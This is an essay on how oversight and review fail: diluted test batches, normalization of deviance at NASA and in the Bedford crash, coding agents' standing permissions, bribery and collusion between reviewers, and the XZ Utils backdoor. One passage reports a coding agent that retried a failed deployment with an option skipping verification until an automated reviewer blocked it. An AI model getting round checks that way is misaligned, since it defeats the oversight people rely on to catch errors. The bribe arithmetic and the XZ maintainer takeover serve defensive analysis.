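A large test can overstate how well a reviewer catches bad requests, because people find targets more easily when targets are more common. If one real request in 1,000 is bad, adding 30 planted items to a batch of 1,000 makes bad requests about 30 times as common. Spreading the 30 items over 30,000 requests only doubles the base rate, but the test takes much longer.

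Some safeguards can never be tested often enough to measure their reliability. US nuclear plants face mock attacks that test their guards. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant had one about every eight years before September 2001 and about every three years afterwards. Even at the faster rate, 30 tests of one plant would take about 90 years. Regulators can pool results from many plants, but a good average may hide one weak plant.

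It takes far fewer planted bad requests to catch a reviewer who signs everything than to prove that a careful reviewer is reliable. One convincing planted request is enough to catch someone who never refuses. A reviewer who misses half of all bad requests has only a 3% chance of catching five in a row, so catching all five suggests that a reviewer misses fewer than half.

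## Normalization of deviance, or how a skipped step becomes standard practice

Under normalization of deviance, a group can drop a step altogether without using any exception the rule allows, whereas a reviewer who signs without looking still keeps the step in the procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

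Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets and let hot gas escape. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and NASA went ahead.

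The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster described managers who, under pressure to keep to the schedule, knowingly took a chance and broke NASA's rules. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the earlier launches to Russian roulette. NASA had found damaged seals after previous flights and kept launching because the last flight had returned safely.

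In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she also expected to find misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three of the most controversial decisions with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. In 1985, for example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before every remaining flight that year. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review and allowed an exception. The commission misread the waivers as evidence that the manager had ignored the constraint.

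Vaughan found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers discovered damage to the seals, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The first such decision set a numerical standard for tolerable damage. When the next mission succeeded, the decision became a precedent, and over the years engineers and managers accepted more and more erosion without having to decide to abandon the original standard. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the earlier assessments.

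Other people at NASA might have stopped this drift, but they saw little of the evidence. Engineers at the lowest level of the pre-launch review argued for days over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the same material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes. The warnings were also mixed, since a damaged seal might lead to a repair and then several flights without damage. On the night before the launch, the engineers needed hard data to overturn an accepted view and did not have enough.

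The two accounts call for different remedies. A manager who knowingly gambles may stop if he expects punishment. Vaughan argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that deterrence does not work once deviance has become normal. People who believe they are following the rules have no reason to think a penalty applies to them.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's case persuasive but questioned how she ruled out wrongdoing. People can follow a procedure in bad faith, so evidence that managers followed the rules does not prove that they believed the seals were safe. He wrote that her argument "tends to assume what needs to be proven". She also had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest.

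Meiksins saw no clear evidence that anyone had consciously used the rules as cover, so his objection does not support the earlier story that the managers were reckless gamblers. The launch records document the gradual change in the standard, but his objection makes the managers' sincerity less certain. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had fought hard against the launch and objected for another reason. He told Vaughan that her account made him and his colleagues "sound like puppets".

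NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The investigation board, which Vaughan was asked to join, reached conclusions similar to those about Challenger.

### The crash at Bedford

NASA's safety standard loosened even though staff kept the paperwork in order. Two pilots whose plane crashed in 2014 had stopped performing a step that was still on their checklist.

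On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the plane is on the ground so that wind cannot damage them. They had also skipped the flight-control check, in which a pilot moves each control as far as it will go. The check would have revealed that the lock was still on before they left the parking area.

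The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined data from the plane's recorder. According to its report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and warned that they could be fired for disregarding procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The company had passed outside safety audits, most recently in 2012, when the auditors did not observe the crew on a flight. Nobody at the company routinely examined the flight data, which would have exposed the habit.

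The NTSB judged the omissions intentional but had little direct evidence of the pilots' reasons. Its explanation draws on earlier research into "procedural drift". A crew that performs a check hundreds of times and never finds a fault may start to see it as a waste of effort, and skipping it then becomes normal practice. These two pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other for years, so a newcomer was rarely present to ask about the missing step. At large airlines, pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met, which makes such habits harder to establish.

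Airline crews also depart from procedure intentionally. The NTSB cites safety audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, in which crews did so at least once on 49% of flights. Most of these departures evidently do not end in a crash, which helps explain why they persist.

### What the industry survey could not explain

At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) investigated how common the Bedford crew's habit was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did not complete the required check before 25,381 of these flights (17.66%). They performed only part of it before 15.62% of flights and none of it before 2.03%.

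Werfelman (2016) reported this in *Bad Habits*, a Flight Safety Foundation article whose subtitle described nearly one-fifth of business pilots as having "habitually neglected" the check. But the survey counted flights, not pilots, so the result would be the same whether 18% of crews never did a full check or every crew cut it short on 18% of flights. An operator needs to find a few crews with bad habits in the first case, while the whole industry has a problem in the second.

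The recorders also could not show why a crew left out part of a check. Some pilots may have thought it pointless, and others may have been interrupted or misunderstood what the manufacturer required. The NBAA noted that manufacturers describe the check differently. Only about 1% of business operators had a program to monitor flight data. If those operators were more careful than most, the rate of incomplete checks may have been higher elsewhere.

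News of the crash had a limited effect. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary findings, but by December 2015 it was back at the three-year average of 2.03%. The share with a partial check or none hardly changed, from 17.66% up to the final accident report to 17.58% in the three months after it.

### Why a clean record misleads

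Suppose that skipping a check causes a disaster once in 1,000 flights. This number is only an illustration, not an estimate for the Gulfstream. The chance that a crew can skip the check 175 times without a disaster is

0.999¹⁷⁵ ≈ 84%

If skipping the check were completely safe, the chance of 175 uneventful flights in a row would be 100%. If it caused a disaster on about one flight in 1,000, the chance would still be about 84%. A crew that starts out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should therefore still give the dangerous one a probability of about 46% after those flights. At that disaster rate, a passenger who took two such flights a week would have about a 10% chance of being in a disaster each year.

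| Risk each time the check is skipped | Chance of 175 uneventful flights | Flights needed for a 95% chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | About 300 |

A long clean record is evidence against a very high risk from skipping the check, but one crew will rarely fly enough to detect a risk of 1 in 1,000. The crew does see that skipping the check saves a little time on every flight.

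NASA's record of successful shuttle launches was also weak evidence of safety. Feynman used past performance to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per launch, while NASA's management claimed it was 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight, after 24 successes. Even at Feynman's estimate, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%, so they provided little evidence of which figure was right.

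The shuttle's seals kept coming back damaged. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, quotes Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the engineers cannot claim the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the design has already failed. NASA's engineers should have treated flights with eroded seals as warnings, but they counted them as successes.

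The same reasoning applies to payments. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the clerk misses 10% of frauds, a company that drops the manager's signature will lose money on about one payment in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of making 1,000 payments without a loss. Its record is also a poorer guide to the future than a pilot's, because a fraudster, unlike a gust lock, can learn that nobody asks for the second signature and start sending forgeries.

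### Standing permissions for coding agents

Users who tire of a coding agent's permission prompts can turn many of them off. An *allow-rule* is a standing permission to run certain commands without asking, and *bypass mode* turns off the prompts for a whole session. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often Claude Code users do this.

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which can control much of a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
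- Users started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode.
- At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Many of the allow-rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one in the first case, and about half did in the second.

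UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 18,000 configuration files that developers had published. The headline is broader than the finding. According to SecurityBrief UK, one in five developers had given agents unrestricted permission to delete files. UpGuard sells security services, and developers who publish their settings may not be typical.

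The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), a software developer, recommended Rehberger's essay and worried that people will not take the danger of hijacked agents seriously until an attack causes headline-grabbing harm. The clean-record calculation supports this worry, because a developer who has run 175 sessions without prompts and lost nothing has learned little about a risk of 1 in 1,000 per session.

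But many of these users are not breaking any rule, since the product offers the settings and a developer who works alone can decide how to protect her own computer. The prompts may also have given her little protection, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

Some users may also be replacing one kind of supervision with another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, although The Decoder describes the difference as small.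 Watching the agent may be a sensible use of attention if the user can step in before the damage is done.

### Telling adaptation from drift

One way to tell whether a shortcut is reasonable or dangerous is to set aside its clean record, identify the worst thing it could let through, and ask what else would stop it.

An allow-rule for a command that only lists file names easily passes this test because the worst result is minor. A rule that allows any Python program fails on a laptop that holds passwords and the only copy of someone's work. The same rule may be reasonable on a temporary machine with no passwords or internet access, where the agent can destroy only what the user is ready to lose. Anthropic's figures do not include where people used bypass mode, so some of the 25% may pass.

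The answer to the second question needs evidence too. NASA's engineers could have pointed to the second O-ring in each joint as a backup. But they had found damage to some of the second rings as well, so the backup was weaker than it looked. The plane at Bedford had a mechanism that should have prevented takeoff with the gust lock on, but it did not work as intended.

Asking whether the group would put its shortcut in writing is less useful. Secrecy is a bad sign, but groups also document their shortcuts, as NASA did with its signed waivers. A written decision helps only if someone later checks whether the reasons for it still hold.

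### Monitoring, spoken checklists and interlocks

Skipped checks are far more common than crashes, so an operator can detect them long before they cause one. If a crew skips part of the check on 17.66% of flights, an operator that examines 16 flights has a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped check. The operator would need about 3,000 flights to have the same chance of seeing a disaster with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight.

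Modern aircraft already record the movement of the controls, so software can search the recordings for missing checks. The results have to go to someone who can act on them and who did not skip the checks. At Bedford, the chief pilot would have learned nothing new from a report sent only to him. The recordings can also show only that the controls moved, not whether the pilot was paying attention.

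A spoken checklist makes a skipped step noticeable at the time. In the *challenge-verification-response* method that the NTSB recommends, one pilot reads out an item, the crew verifies it, and the other pilot calls out the result. The Bedford pilots did not discuss any of their checklists on the night of the crash. Someone who had flown with the captain told investigators that the captain knew the checklists by heart and did not normally ask for them to be completed formally.

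This method still depends on habit, and two people can drop it together. In a 1990 NASA study, two of six airline crews failed to perform all their checklists even with researchers observing them. Changing the pairs makes a shared shortcut harder to sustain. A company could similarly rotate the people who review payments. The second reviewer could also ask the first which number he called, instead of whether he called.

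An *interlock* is a device that physically prevents an action until a condition is met, so it works even if everyone forgets the rule. The Gulfstream had one between the gust lock and the throttle. With the lock on, the throttle levers should have moved no more than 6 degrees, which would have kept the plane from gaining significant speed. The NTSB concluded that this limit would most likely have prevented the accident. But when investigators tested nine other planes of the same type, the levers moved three to four times as far as intended.

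Gulfstream had used a review of engineering drawings to show regulators that the design met the rules, and nobody had tested whether the interlock worked. The Federal Aviation Administration missed the fault when it certified the plane. After the crash, Gulfstream began work on a modification that was expected to include recurring checks of the interlock.

Software can impose similar limits on a coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can write a *deny rule*, which blocks a tool or command and always overrides an allow rule. Claude Code enforces the rule itself, so the block doesn't depend on the AI model choosing to obey. This matters because agents can skip steps too. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent's software deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped verification. The company's automated reviewer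 blocked the second attempt.

Automated review also suspends the broadest allow-rules while leaving narrow ones in force. But the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so the habit this protection is meant to correct can also undo it. A company that relies on a deny rule should test it, for example by having an agent attempt a harmless command that the rule should block.

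## Collusion between reviewers and those they review

Flight recordings and spoken checklists help people who have slipped into a bad habit, but they are much less effective against a reviewer who has agreed with the requester to let a bad request through. Such a reviewer may be rested, well trained and fully informed, and can use that knowledge to make the approval look sound.

### When a bribe pays

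The economist Jean Tirole built the standard model of this problem. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a *principal*, such as a factory owner, cannot watch an *agent*, such as a worker, and hires a *supervisor* to report on the agent. The supervisor is the reviewer, and the agent is the person under review. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the engineer and the worker cannot trade favors, honest reports cost the owner little. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports faults.

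This arrangement fails once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Every fault the engineer leaves out raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the gain. The engineer then always reports the figure that earns them the most, so his reports contain no information and the owner would do better not to hire him. If the owner later sees a result that depends on quality, such as customer returns, he can recover some of the benefit by tying the engineer's pay to it.

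A numerical example shows when a bribe is worth offering. Suppose a requester gains 100,000 from a false approval. The reviewer has a 20% chance of getting caught, and would then lose 300,000 in pay, fines and future work. The reviewer's expected loss is

0.2 × 300,000 = 60,000

Any bribe between 60,000 and 100,000 leaves both of them better off on average. More generally, a bribe can work when

*G* > *n* × *p* × *L*

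where *G* is the requester's gain, *n* the number of reviewers who must each be bribed, *p* the chance that a reviewer gets caught and *L* what the reviewer then loses. With *G* at 100,000 and *L* at 300,000, the smallest workable bribes are as follows.

| Chance of getting caught (*p*) | Cost of bribing one reviewer | Cost of bribing two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 20% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
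| 30% | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| 40% | 120,000 | 240,000 |

If the chance of detection is 20%, a company can block the bribe by adding a second reviewer, who also wants 60,000. Or it can keep one reviewer and raise the chance of detection above one third.

Both remedies are less secure than the table suggests, because one bargain may cover many approvals. If two bribed reviewers can pass three such requests before anyone checks their work, the requester spends 120,000 to gain 300,000. The formula also assumes that reviewers care only about money and judge their risks correctly. Some would refuse any sum, and others would accept far less than the risk justifies because they don't expect to get caught.

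There is good evidence that people bribe less when they think exposure is more likely. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when the game included a monitor who could report and penalize it, which the researchers attribute to players' belief that the monitor would expose them.

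### Payments that are not money

Cash is a risky way to pay a reviewer because it can serve as evidence. Tirole therefore expected most hidden payments to take other forms. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. A defense contractor can hire the official who used to oversee it and, if anyone objects, cite the official's talent. Courts won't enforce these arrangements, so they usually depend on a long relationship in which each side expects future favors.

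A reviewer can earn goodwill by checking less. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could cheat for money when reporting their own performance, and a leader chose whether to check. Participants regarded leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and invested more in them in a later game. Checking less improved the relationship when the cheating did not come at the leader's expense. A clerk who approves false claims on an employer's money is in the same position.

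A requester may also pay the reviewer to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this form of collusion to Tirole's model. If the fraud is discovered, the reviewer can claim to have missed it. A seeded test can expose the arrangement if the planted request appears to come from the requester who paid, because the reviewer no longer reads that requester's requests.

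### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best field evidence on collusion comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how industrial pollution auditors were assigned and paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

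In practice, plants shopped for lenient auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and randomly placed 233 under a new one with four parts:

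- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

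Late in the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could check auditors' reports in both groups. At the old-system plants, 56% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limits, but auditors reported about 85% of their own readings as compliant, which means they falsely cleared about 29% of readings.

The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract least attention. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Plants aiming for the limit to save money on filters would not explain the difference, because the backchecks would then have clustered there too.

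Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more violations at the plants where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

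About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because the dirtiest plants had much more to fear from honest audits than plants slightly over a limit. The regulator threatened to close or cut off more than 70% of plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but under 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half.

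A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average reduction. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment measures their combined effect. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably not have worked alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no backchecks can keep the extra money or pass some of it to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when readings are occasionally repeated. Random assignment does not produce honest measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them.

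Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues interpret the jump as a separate effect of the bonuses. That is plausible, but they introduced the bonuses for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed that January could have contributed.

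Backchecks are particularly effective against habitual collusion. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 20% for a single false reading. A single mismatch is weak evidence because pollution changes from day to day, but those changes don't explain why an auditor's readings are nearly always lower than the backchecks.

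The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and that the lower pollution was worth $7,300. Even if they overestimated the benefit threefold, it would still have exceeded the cost. A longer trial might have produced weaker results, since plants and auditors would have had time to win over the backcheckers.

Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in January 2015. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, the new guidelines include random assignment and accuracy checks. 3ie does not say whether they also include the central pool or the accuracy bonus. If plants still pay their auditors directly, the experiment is a less reliable guide to how well the reform works.

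### Whether two reviewers collude less than one

In the bribe calculation, a second reviewer doubles the requester's costs. Many companies and governments require a second reviewer for this reason, a rule known as the *four-eyes principle*. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the rule with 192 people in Munich and found more corruption with two officials than with one.

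One player, the client, could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could either keep the bribe and do nothing or deliver a corrupt favor, which cost her 4 units, earned the client 16 and cost the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds.

In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they exchanged messages for a minute. After that, either could block the deal by holding out.

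| Officials | Share of possible deals that succeeded | Average bribe offered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 3.2 units |
| Two, sharing one bribe | 42% | 4.2 units |
| Two, each receiving the full amount | 47% | 3.6 units |

If the officials had decided independently, the veto could only have reduced the number of corrupt deals. Schikora attributes the increase to the difficulty of enforcing a bribe, since a client who has paid cannot sue an official who fails to deliver. In any one round, the official does best by keeping the money without delivering, but clients will then stop paying. Pairs who could discuss this were better at seeing that a reliable official earns more in the long run.

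Single officials were not necessarily more honest, because a deal also counted as unsuccessful when the official took the bribe and cheated the client. But the public loses most when the official does what the bribe was for, so the pairs did more harm whatever their motives.

The experiment is a weaker test of the bribe calculation, because no client had to pay two full bribes to two officials who each bore the full cost. Officials who shared a bribe also shared the 4-unit cost of the favor. When each official received the full amount, the client paid only once. The cost was also fixed, so adding a second official did not raise the risk of exposure, whereas in a real office a colleague might talk. The results show that a veto alone is not enough to prevent bribery, but a second reviewer may still deter it if each reviewer faces a separate and serious penalty.

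In another laboratory game, requiring two people on the briber's side to agree made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

### Why pairs lie together

Colleagues may collude without a bribe if both gain from the same lie. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied this with pairs of people who rolled dice in private. The first player reported a number to the second, who then rolled and reported too. Each stood to earn that many euros if the numbers matched, and nothing otherwise.

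In a dice-rolling experiment, pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches in 20 rounds, according to Pacific Standard's *We are all dirty dirty liars*. Honest pairs would have averaged about 3.3. The second player was in much the same position as a reviewer, because an honest report would usually have cost both players their money. Pairs also reported more matches than people who rolled both numbers alone, according to *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*. A later group repeated the experiment and found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

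Brazen lying became less common when the two players no longer gained equally from a match, and it made almost no difference which player's pay the researchers changed. An organization may therefore weaken collusion by keeping a reviewer's bonus from rising with the requester's, for example by making the finance manager's pay independent of the sales she approves.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 studies of joint lying, with 10,923 participants and 21 tasks. On a scale where 0% is honest reporting and 100% is the most profitable lie, the average result was about 36%. Nobody could be punished for lying, so people who cared only about money would have scored 100%. The lower average means that many participants held back.

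Groups lied more when the stakes were higher and less when their lies hurt someone outside the group. When the same people played repeatedly, they lied more if their partners did, and lying increased over the rounds. A company that always pairs the same two reviewers gives this pattern time to develop. Showing reviewers which people would bear the loss from a false approval might also help, though the studies did not test this on working reviewers.

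These results don't show how often a company's reviewers will collude under a real threat of dismissal, but they do suggest that a bribe calculation leaves out something important. *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* argues that costs and benefits often fail to explain joint corruption, because people also want to build a relationship with their partner. A reviewer who wants that relationship may let a bad request through for far less than the 60,000 in the example.

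### Random assignment and rotation

Random assignment stops requesters from choosing a lenient reviewer. Suppose one reviewer in 20 takes bribes. If requesters can choose their reviewer, the dishonest requesters can all go to that one. If the company assigns reviewers at random, only 5% of bad requests will reach a corrupt reviewer. With two reviewers drawn at random from a large pool, both will be corrupt only 0.25% of the time. The joint-lying studies suggest this last figure is optimistic, because an honest reviewer may follow a dishonest partner.

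A requester can still approach whoever gets the assignment. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors at the start of each year, which left plants plenty of time to make an offer. Random assignment probably worked because auditors no longer competed to be lenient, rather than because it took plants by surprise. A company that reviews payments can achieve both effects by choosing the reviewer only when a request arrives and hiding the reviewer's name from the requester.

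Rotating reviewers limits how long a reviewer and a requester can profit from a corrupt arrangement. Suppose a bribed reviewer is worth 25,000 a month to the requester, and the reviewer wants 60,000 to cover the risk of exposure. Over a year, the arrangement is worth 300,000 to the requester, far more than the bribe. If the company moves the reviewer after two months, it is worth only 50,000, and the requester would lose money by paying the bribe. The difference would be smaller if longer schemes were also more likely to be discovered.

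Gujarat's old system shows how rotation can fail. Plants had to change audit firms under a three-year limit, but they chose the replacements themselves, so lenient firms could always find another client. Rotation protects better when someone other than the party under review picks the next reviewer.

Short assignments also leave reviewers knowing less about what they review. Tirole regarded consulting firms as partly a response to collusion, since their staff have short relationships with the people they examine, but noted that they are expensive and often see less than an insider would. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books.

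Scientific journals use a related safeguard when they hide authors and referees from each other. As Tirole pointed out, anonymity turns each review into a one-off encounter, so authors and referees have little chance to trade favors. But it does not restrain an editor who knows both names, chooses the referees and makes the final decision. An editor and an author can trade favors for years unless the journal also controls which editor handles each paper.

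### Leniency for the first to confess

An organization can also try to make the partners distrust each other by pardoning the first one who confesses. In the bribe example, the reviewer had a 20% chance of getting caught. If there is also an independent 20% chance that the requester confesses first, the reviewer's risk rises to

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

The expected loss is then 108,000, more than the requester can gain from the approval.

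Leib, lead author of the review of joint lying, has suggested forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing. She reasons from the finding that lying spreads within groups, which makes early disclosure valuable. That is a reason to try pardons but not evidence that they work. Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, cites leniency and the four-eyes principle as examples of standard anti-corruption practices that critics have found costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

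Leniency for people who confess could backfire by making bribery more dependable. A briber normally risks that the reviewer will take the money and then refuse to deliver, but a requester who can confess safely can threaten to expose that reviewer. The clients in Schikora's experiment could not make this threat. A company could remove the threat by offering pardons only to reviewers. If it requires two reviewers, each still has to worry that the other will confess.

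### Pay and discretion

The Gujarat results strongly support paying reviewers centrally instead of having requesters pay them, as long as someone also checks the reviewers' work. Central pay removes the fear of losing a client, but a requester can still add a secret bribe. Raising the reviewer's pay also helps, because a reviewer with a better job has more to lose. In the example, doubling the loss from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the expected loss to 120,000 and deters the bribe. But if the chance of getting caught is close to zero, no realistic salary is enough. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

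Bonuses for accuracy need an independent measure of the truth. An inspector can measure a plant's wastewater again, but nobody can repeat an editor's judgment of a paper and expect the same answer. Paying reviewers like the editor by how often they agree with a colleague might just lead them to coordinate their answers.

Organizations can also limit collusion by giving reviewers less discretion. Tirole saw the fear of collusion as one reason why large organizations run on impersonal rules. A foreman may have no power to excuse a worker's absence, even when only he knows that the worker has a good reason. The rule wastes his knowledge, but workers gain nothing by bribing him for a day off. A fixed payment limit likewise reduces the incentive to bribe a finance manager, though it delays some legitimate payments.

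Every system of checks relies on someone whom nobody else is checking. Tirole observed that a police corps to watch the police does not solve everything, and Gujarat's backcheckers could have begun taking bribes too. A regulator can reduce this risk by occasionally sending two colleges to the same plant without telling either about the other. A corrupt backchecker who does not know what the other inspector reported cannot be sure that a false reading will match, whereas the second player in the dice experiment could lie successfully because he had already seen the first player's number.

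## How outsiders win over or become the reviewer

An outsider who can't bribe a reviewer may still be able to win her over or take her place. A bribed reviewer knows she is breaking the rule, so a pardon may tempt her to confess. But a reviewer who sincerely believes the request deserves approval has nothing to confess, and neither does an attacker who was properly appointed to the post.

In the payment example, a fraudster hired as finance manager can put a genuine second signature on every payment. An auditor can then catch the fraud only by checking whether the payments themselves were sound, because the right person signed them all.

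### How a stranger took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Until 2022 its creator, Lasse Collin, ran it alone as an unpaid hobby. As its *maintainer*, he decided which proposed changes to accept and published new versions. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how a contributor using the name Jia Tan came to share that job.

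Jia Tan sent a first small, harmless change in October 2021, and useful ones followed. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin still hadn't accepted one of Jia Tan's changes, although he had accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologized for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

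The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded the list that he was not paid. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and asked why Collin did not hand over the project. By the end of the month Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a new version for the first time. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a *backdoor* and published it in version 5.6.0. This hidden code would have let an attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in.

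The attacker still needed Linux distributors to adopt the new version. In March someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had earlier contributed code that the backdoor relied on, asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to take the latest release. In the exchange reproduced in Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, a Debian contributor objected to someone other than the package's usual maintainer making such a large change. Another account, probably also invented, answered that a bug needed fixing and dismissed "a policy debate over who is proper to do this upload". Debian took the update the same day.

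The evidence that these accounts were fake is strong but circumstantial. Cox says many of the addresses appear nowhere else online. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that some accounts' encryption keys were at most a few days old when the accounts sent their first messages, although users can replace old keys. Securelist also considers another explanation, that Jia Tan earned the post honestly and a small team manipulated him in early 2024. The malicious changes went in at unusual hours for Jia Tan, which would fit that explanation, a team sharing the account, or one person in a rush.

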